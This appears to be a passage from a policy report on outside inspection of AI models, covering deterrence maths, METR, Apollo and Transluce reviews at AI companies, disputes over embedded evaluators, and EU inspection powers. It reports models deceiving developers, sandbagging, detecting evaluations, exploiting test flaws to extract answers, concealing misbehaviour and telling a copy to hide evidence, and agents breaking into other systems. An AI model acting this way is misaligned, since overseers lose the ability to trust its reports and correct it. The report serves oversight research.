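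Someone also has to respond to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that researchers knew much more about the procedures for controlling agencies than about when individual legislators step in. Wikisum's *Moe* summarises Terry Moe's criticism that such theories show how Congress could control agencies, but not that it does. Legislators have an incentive to act only when it might affect their re-election, so they do not act on some alarms. According to LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*, Elaine Kamarck considers police patrols essential even though they bring few political rewards.

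A lack of complaints may mean that nothing is wrong or that the complaint process doesn't work. A regulator could test the process by submitting a complaint about a fault it knows is real and seeing whether anyone acts on it.

### How much inspection deters

Suppose a developer can gain G by cutting corners, for example by skipping tests for bias. Let p be the chance that a reviewer inspects the model, d the chance that an inspection finds the fault, and S the sanction if it does. The developer expects to lose p × d × S by cutting corners, so a developer that cares only about money complies when

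$$p\,d\,S\ \ge\ G$$

If the sanction is ten times the gain, p × d must be at least 10%. The table shows the lowest inspection rate that deters the developer.

| Chance that an inspection finds the fault (d) | Rate needed if S = 10G | Rate needed if S = 50G |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 4% |
| 12% | 83% | 17% |
| 5% | Impossible | 40% |

At d = 5% and S = 10G, the formula gives an inspection rate of 200%, so even inspecting every model would not be enough. The 12% row is close to the success rate of Anthropic's AI auditors when they used a natural language autoencoder to find a model's hidden motive without its training data. Better audit tools help deter developers as well as find faults, because a developer that knows the tools are poor has little to fear from them.

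A larger sanction can make up for rare or weak inspections, within limits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive a similar condition for applicants who might fake details. In their model, limited liability or the law caps the penalty. They also show that two policies with the same expected penalty deter cheating equally well but can differ in how much they harm honest people. Inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent, and severe penalties make those mistakes more harmful. AI audits carry this risk too, since the team in the sandbagging game suspected all three models that weren't sandbagging.

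*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the faults in those it checks. A given fault has a 32% chance of discovery in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. The book concludes that improving detection matters more than adding auditors. In the formula, however, raising the share of controls checked has the same effect as raising the detection rate by the same proportion. The reason to favor detection is that automated checks can improve it cheaply. The 69% figure also depends on each audit having an independent chance of finding the fault, whereas a method that can't detect a particular bias will miss it every year.

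The maker's offer of access allows inspections, but it does not make them more likely or create a sanction. If the maker knows that nobody plans to inspect, the probability of inspection (p) is zero, and even a very large sanction (S) deters nothing.

### Inspections that nobody has promised

The threshold assumes that the developer knows the inspection rate and that reviewers will stick to it. But if the threat of inspection makes every developer comply, inspections find nothing, and a reviewer who pays for them would do better to stop. Developers who realise this can cut corners again, which makes inspections worthwhile again.

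Game theorists call this an inspection game. Let c be the cost of an inspection, B the value to the reviewer of catching a fault, and q the chance that a developer cuts corners. Inspecting is worthwhile if q × d × B is greater than c. When dB > c and dS > G, the game has only a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options:

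$$p^*=\frac{G}{dS},\qquad q^*=\frac{c}{dB}$$

The inspection rate p* equals the threshold, but developers still cut corners with probability q*. Suppose the sanction is ten times the gain from cutting corners, an inspection finds half of all faults and costs $400,000, and catching a fault is worth $2 million to the reviewer. Reviewers then inspect 20% of the time, and developers cut corners 40% of the time. If reviewers had committed in advance to inspecting at 20%, or just above it, developers would have had no reason to cut corners.

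Doubling the sanction S in this game halves the inspection rate to 10%, but developers still cut corners 40% of the time because q* does not depend on S. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model of AI training in which one AI checks another's answers. Heavier penalties for bad answers reduce the checking, and the rate of good answers depends on the checker's own payoffs.

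Standing access can help by making inspections cheaper. If it halved c to $200,000, q* would fall from 40% to 20%. But if an inspection still cost more than dB ($1 million in this example), nobody would inspect and every developer would cut corners.

Rasmusen compares the two arrangements for a tax authority. In the example, an audit costs the authority 1, obeying the law costs the taxpayer 1, the fine for cheating is 10, and the authority gains 4 from preventing or catching cheating. If the authority decides case by case, it audits 10% of the time and 25% of people cheat. If it announces random audits at a 10% rate and must carry them out, everyone obeys and its payoff rises from 3 to 3.9. At exactly 10%, people do equally well by cheating or obeying, and Rasmusen assumes that they obey. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows more generally that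 a player who can commit to a strategy in advance does at least as well as in the game without commitment.

Deterrence therefore requires reviewers to commit to inspecting, because the maker's offer only lets them. A regulator would make that commitment if it announced that it would examine a random sample of hiring models each year and had the budget to do so.

A long period without inspections can also weaken deterrence. In the model in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025), a firm doesn't know whether its inspector can audit regularly. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector can't. After a long enough silence, any firm that weighs the costs and benefits breaks the rules, even if a capable inspector would be trying as hard as possible.

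Suppose a developer thinks its inspector is equally likely to be underfunded, with a 5% chance of auditing in any year, or well funded, with a 40% chance. The developer then expects a 22.5% chance of an audit in the first year. After four years without one, it should put the chance that the inspector is underfunded at 86%, which lowers the expected audit rate to 9.8%. That is just below the 10% needed for deterrence when S = 10G and every inspection succeeds. Lukyanov's model also includes the future profits a firm would lose if caught, so a patient firm might keep complying for much longer.

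Even an audit that finds nothing shows that the inspector can act. If a record lists only violations, readers can't distinguish such an audit from no audit at all. The maker of the hiring model should therefore publish the number of audits as well as their findings.

### Faults nobody knows about

The threat of a sanction can influence only choices, so it deters faults that a developer knows about or could find. For example, the racial gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured hardly appeared with short prompts. A developer that had tried only short prompts could truthfully have said it knew of no bias, although better tests would have revealed it. The threat of inspection can encourage those tests if the sanction covers faults the developer should have found. If the sanction covers only known faults, the developer may be safer not running them.

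Even a huge sanction can't prevent a defect that nobody knows about and that no reasonable test by the developer would reveal. Somebody has to discover it, and the chance of that in one round of inspections is p × d, regardless of S. Suppose reviewers inspect a random 10% of hiring models each year and always find any bias. With S = 10G, this is enough to deter deliberate corner-cutting. But 90% of the accidentally biased models go uninspected each year, and it takes seven years to find half of them. Employers would probably have replaced most of those models by then.

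Low inspection rates are therefore much easier to defend as a check on concealment than on accidental faults. Both problems matter in hiring, where a model can treat applicants unequally even if nobody intended it to.

### Who would notice the harm

Complaints could direct inspections to the right models, but only if someone can tell that something is wrong. A company may well notice when an AI agent breaks into its servers, but a rejected applicant sees one decision and usually has nothing to compare it with.

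Suppose the hiring model recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, and would recommend 30% of women if it were unbiased. Out of every 100 women, it rejects 76, of whom 70 would have been rejected anyway. The other 6, about 8% of the rejected women, lost an interview because of the bias. Even a woman who knew about the bias could not tell whether it had affected her, and if all 76 complained, 70 would be wrong about their own case. A reviewer who investigated a few of the complaints might find nothing and start to ignore the rest.

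The pattern is visible only to someone with access to many applications, such as the employer, a regulator or a trade union that collects its members' results. They also have to tally the outcomes, since very few of Kuhl and Bush's participants mentioned the bias in the advice they received. Publishing interview rates for each group would alert outsiders to possible bias without relying on one applicant to suspect it.

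The same difficulty arises with other recommendations. A patient may notice a side effect but can't know whether a different treatment would have worked better. A policy that applies to a whole country may leave no unaffected group for comparison.

### A model that cites its own openness

The hiring model could end each recommendation with a statement that the employer should trust the model because anyone may inspect its weights and reasoning. A biased model can produce this statement as easily as an unbiased one. Economists call communication "cheap talk" when the speaker can make it without giving anything up, and Rasmusen notes that it is useless in some games because every player would make the same announcement.

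Bayes' rule gives the value of such a statement as evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{offer})}{P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{offer})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})}\times\frac{P(\text{offer}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{offer}\mid\text{faulty})}$$

Suppose an employer starts out 80% confident that a model is sound. If nobody has inspected the model and nobody is likely to, the maker of a faulty model can offer access as freely as the maker of a sound one. The offer is then equally likely in either case, so the employer should remain 80% confident.

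The offer means more if a credible reviewer could accept it, since a maker hiding a fault would then risk being found out. Suppose an employer is 80% confident that a model is sound, and that 90% of makers with sound models would offer access but only 30% of makers hiding a fault would. If hidden faults are the only kind, an offer should raise the employer's confidence to 92%, and a refusal should lower it to 36%. But a maker that doesn't know about its model's fault would offer access as readily as one whose model is sound, so the offer can be evidence against a hidden fault but not against an honest mistake.

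This evidence comes from the maker's conduct, and the model's sentence adds nothing to it. The model might produce that sentence because someone put it in the system prompt or because its training text contained similar claims, even if the maker has since withdrawn the offer. The employer should confirm with the maker that the offer exists, what it includes, and who has the money and authority to use it.

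A completed inspection can also provide evidence against accidental faults. Suppose an employer is 80% confident that a model is sound, and reviewers who never raise false alarms inspect it and find nothing. The employer's confidence should rise to 89% if the reviewers' methods detect half of all faults, but only to 81% if they detect 5%. To judge the result, the employer needs to know who inspected the model, which version they examined, what they looked for and how often their methods find that kind of fault. Even a sound model can make a bad recommendation about a particular applicant. If nobody has inspected the model, it would be more accurate for its output to state that inspection is permitted but has not happened, and the employer should check the recommendation as carefully as before.

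## What outside reviewers at AI companies have been given and have found

Some AI companies have given outside reviewers access. METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, did most of the reviews described here. They looked at dangers such as models deceiving their developers, so their findings can't show whether a hiring model treats applicants fairly. But the maker of a hiring model would have to settle the same questions with a reviewer, including which records and staff the reviewer can consult and who decides what is published.

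### Testing a model shortly before release

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms OpenAI offered outside assessors. They received early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and several could read the chain of thought directly. OpenAI offered all of them payment, in money or free use of its models, and the payment never depended on the results. METR accepts free model access and use but no monetary payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

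OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. Assessors needed its written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included the output of any model that OpenAI had not released by the planned publication date, and anything assessors discovered by using that model. One excerpt ended the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Another made the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor bound by it could not explain the limits on its work without permission.

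Reviews on such terms can still change what a developer does. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve with them in areas such as biology and hacking. Few organisations outside the major developers could have repeated the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results. OpenAI alone decided which recommendations to adopt, but it changed the training process in response, recorded the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

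Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 18 reviews since August 2024, including 13 of OpenAI's models. Several contain findings unfavorable to the developer. An early version of Claude Opus 4 used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to underperform on purpose in some tests.

Low rates of misbehaviour have proved harder to interpret. In 2026, Apollo had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to its chain of thought on two of them. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, it mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. It had similar difficulty in October with Google's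 Gemini 4 Argon, which misbehaved much less than its predecessors but mentioned being tested more. When the testers asked Argon whether it was in an evaluation, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo also declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

In these cases the reviewer used the access the developer gave but still couldn't reach a firm judgement. A developer could truthfully say that Apollo tested Astra and found very little misbehaviour, but a customer who heard only that would be badly misled.

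### METR's reviews of companies and their models

In May 2026, METR tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

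Apollo Research cites this report to make the point that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, a company's monitors may not cover every place where it uses the model, and nobody could discover that from the weights. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, and OpenAI gave it updated answers to some of the questions a month later.

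Those answers were part of METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI also gave METR access to two versions of the model and to its raw chain of thought. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On some software tasks, it exploited flaws in the test to learn about hidden checks or extract the expected answer.

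The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. This was the most important question about the model's abilities, and METR based its answer on long-term trends and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

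The findings about behaviour were firmer. METR's tests and OpenAI's incident reports showed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In some of OpenAI's incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, since this suggested that it would also catch more serious misconduct. METR credited OpenAI's monitoring, its willingness to share incidents and its policy of not training against the chain of thought, since such training would encourage a model to hide its intentions there.

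This reassurance is limited because a company's monitors may miss incidents. If they catch 20, there may have been 21 or 200. They are also likely to catch clumsy misbehaviour more easily than careful misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought outsiders could not settle this with tests before release, and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

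OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it said their review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". METR still supported this kind of trial as a way to work out how outside reviews should operate before anyone makes them formal.

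METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on the agents' transcripts in their six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Apollo argues that tests of the model's final version could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It concludes that outside evaluators should work inside the company while models are still in training and internal use.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

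METR had more time at Anthropic, where it investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, for a total of roughly 1,100 hours, or the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the reviewers also had employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models.

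METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

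Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The 80% estimate is a judgement about causes, so it depends much more on the interviews and internal records than the benchmark trend does.

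The access also allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. A reviewer with only the published report would have found it hard to challenge Anthropic on that point.

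Readers can check much less of this than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because the research concerned how Anthropic was speeding up its work. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to reveal whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

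These rights to describe what is missing are valuable because readers know that there is a gap and roughly how large it is, and can decide whether to trust METR about the rest. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, a reviewer might have been unable to reveal even that there was a gap. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't interpret evidence they haven't seen.

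Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the report had led many people to expect major advances sooner. The report also prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that help build more powerful ones, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Promises of access like an employee's

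On September 12, 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. He proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators so that others could verify the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

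*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on October 16 that METR would have employee-level access at Anthropic. Yet Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for its November report. Neither "employee-level" nor "unrestricted" is precise, because an engineer and a receptionist are both employees, and few people at an AI company can open every system.

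The AI Evaluator Forum tried to pin the promise down in an open letter on September 18. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some run or work for organisations that might do the evaluations, so they have an interest in good terms, but they also know from experience where access falls short. The letter sets five conditions:

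1. Evaluators must be independent and keep full editorial control. An AI company must not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings.
2. Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them reveal where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
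4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including by suing them, and the evaluators need funding that will survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

The fifth condition makes "employee-like" access less vague by tying it to what employees who assess the same risks inside the company can access. A reviewer can ask what those employees can open and compare it with what the reviewer can open.

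Apollo Research added its own proposals at the end of the month in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer and report publicly on each. If a reviewer tested the claim that names never affect the hiring model's recommendations, for instance, readers would know what question the review had answered, whereas an open-ended review has no such test of success. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

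The promises then became part of a political agreement, the White House accord of September 29, which calls on AI developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it also calls for an independent committee of each company's board to oversee the findings and the company's response. But it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does allow an evaluator to review controls they helped to design.

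Some experts doubt that embedding is a good idea. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators who share an office and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the plan a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all. These two objections conflict, because the staff who can explain the documents are the ones the evaluator may come to like. Short placements with rotating teams of evaluators would reduce the risk of them befriending staff, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

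An evaluator's identity may also affect how a model behaves. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found in August that leading models changed their behaviour depending on who they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but when models took someone for an employee of an AI company, they reasoned longer and more critically and gave more cautious answers. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning did not. An embedded evaluator whom the model takes for staff may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public gets.

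### OpenAI's first four embedded assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. It announced the four pilots and their rules on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows the pilots' scope, based on descriptions from OpenAI, Transluce and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Material |
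|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints (versions saved during training), training data, test results, monitoring records, some staff |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Model internals, which its researchers analyse with their own software |
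| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with a separate test of its monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each claim could turn out to be false, in keeping with Apollo's own principles.

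Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks. If the logs confirm this, Apollo can report it. If they don't and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused an attestation and how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule keeps unconfirmed claims out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI keep out facts for which employees' accounts are the only evidence.

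Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access from early December, without payment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

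The board committee matters because it is a specific forum in Bovens's sense, with the standing to question the company's managers. It will see findings on internal models that the public will not, but outsiders may never learn whether it acts on them. The ban on publication also covers the models that, by Apollo's argument, most need outside attention, since serious problems can arise long before a release.

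OpenAI's pilots meet the Forum's conditions fairly well on the variety of evaluators and on openness about the terms. They fall short on redaction, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", a much broader category than the critical interests in the letter. The terms that Transluce lists include no protection from retaliation. The pilots fall furthest short on access. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

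Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire therefore stayed independent in the Forum's sense, but a company and its possible buyer still have reasons to please each other.

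### The dispute over OpenAI's promise

The pilots drew criticism as soon as OpenAI announced them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out what evaluators have missed, and messages can show what staff were worried about at the time.

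The rule about approved contacts could especially hinder the kind of discovery that embedding reviewers is meant to allow. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly would first have to be identified to the company. The employees who come forward anyway may be those with the least worrying things to report.

Tomek Korbak, who led the paper on monitoring chains of thought, was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. By early October, OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's words "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI fired the three for their views, but firings can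 discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators whatever the reason for them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written on behalf of a group that supports AI whistleblowers, treats the firings as evidence that letting AI companies supervise themselves is dangerous.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

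The point about standards is only partly right. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Transluce is using the same organisation's AEF-1 standard to document its terms. But no regulator requires companies to follow either, and a company with valuable secrets has some reason to start small. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as honouring the White House accord, which may be true, and did not mention the stronger promise.

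*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

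If Meinke is right, Apollo could comment on whether that part of the training rewarded subversion. It would learn little about the other three claims, which concern tests, internal use and whether a model's reasoning can be detected. OpenAI's November description listed material relevant to all four claims, so the two sides may disagree about which models and periods the list covers. Outsiders can't settle that without seeing the agreement. They know about the dispute only because Apollo secured the right to describe the conditions of its work.

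### What kind of evidence the reviewers used

Weights and activations contributed very little to these findings. Apollo's reviews relied on how models behaved in tests and on what they wrote while reasoning. METR learned about Sol's cheating from test runs, and about its concealment partly from OpenAI's incident reports. The Hugging Face investigation used transcripts. The estimate of Anthropic's acceleration came from benchmark scores, company records and interviews.

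This partly reflects what companies have given outside reviewers. Apollo's review of Astra was inconclusive, which shows why Apollo has asked for activations as well as visible reasoning. Among OpenAI's pilots, only Goodfire's centres on model internals, and it has not yet shown what outsiders can achieve with them at a major developer.

The maker of a hiring model who offered only its weights would be withholding the kinds of material that outside reviewers have so far found most useful. A reviewer would also want the log of past recommendations, the results of the maker's own bias tests, and an hour with whoever chose which tests to run. An employee could point out, for example, that the maker had tested the model only with short prompts, which can hide bias.

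Raw chains of thought have been the most useful part of the models for outside reviewers to see. They may become less useful, because Argon already addressed its evaluators in its chain of thought and newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Company logs and conversations with staff don't have that weakness, although the company chooses what to log and which staff to make available.

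### Reviews that never happened or never appeared

METR lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models since March 2023, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without any company involvement. Anyone can download those models, so the developers could neither refuse access nor demand to approve the results, whereas outside reviewers need the developer's invitation to test a closed model.

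Published lists can't show how often a developer refused a reviewer or offered terms that the reviewer rejected. They also leave out reports that a company blocked or that a reviewer never wrote because approval seemed unlikely. In an invented example, outsiders complete 20 reviews, half of them unfavourable, and companies allow all the favourable reviews and six of the unfavourable ones to appear. Readers would see 16 reports, 37.5% of them unfavourable, and would think the models better than they are. Nobody outside the companies has the information to replace these numbers with real ones.

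The companies have allowed some unwelcome criticism. OpenAI let METR report that Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way, and Anthropic let METR question the company's judgement about the early-warning threshold. But companies could still accept criticism of a model's behaviour in a test while holding back something that would stop a launch.

Apollo and Transluce have the right to describe refusals and redactions, which helps with reviews that take place. Transluce has also promised to list the requests that OpenAI declines, which will give outsiders some of the missing information for the first six weeks. To cover reviews that never start, a developer would have to publish every serious request for access, with its answer and the reason. The maker of a hiring model could do this with little effort from the day it made its offer. If the list were still empty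 two years later, an employer would at least know that nobody had made a serious request.

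## Inspection rights in law and public administration, and how often they are used

METR and Apollo Research entered AI companies by invitation, and the companies chose what to show them. The European Union now has a law that lets officials inspect a model against its maker's wishes and fine the maker for refusing. American states have mostly relied on publication and reporting requirements, and New York City has a law on hiring algorithms that covers situations similar to the rejected nurse's case.

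### Europe's power to open a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office a right to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. *Article 92* of the Act allows an evaluation when the information a company has supplied is not enough to judge whether it is complying. The office can also investigate systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models), and a panel of scientists can prompt it to do so with a formal alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations.

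The Act mentions programming interfaces and source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets a request cover the weights, the computers that host the model, and permission to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs. An evaluator with that permission could suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see what changes, as Apollo has asked to do. The Commission can demand everything the company's own employees can open, whereas Transluce describes its voluntary access at OpenAI as not comparable to an employee's. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the inspectors did, so the company can't learn which tests to prepare for.

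Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners or staff with an AI provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce, the groups with the most experience of examining leading models, all have recent agreements with OpenAI. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but these agreements could make it harder for them to qualify.

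A company that refuses access or gives misleading information faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules on these models. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. By the deterrence formula for inspections, that fine would outweigh a €30 million saving from skipped tests if the Commission had more than a 5% chance of inspecting the model and finding the fault. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

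### What the Commission has used so far

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, access depended on developers agreeing to provide it. Agence Europe (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide access to Mythos.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

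The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

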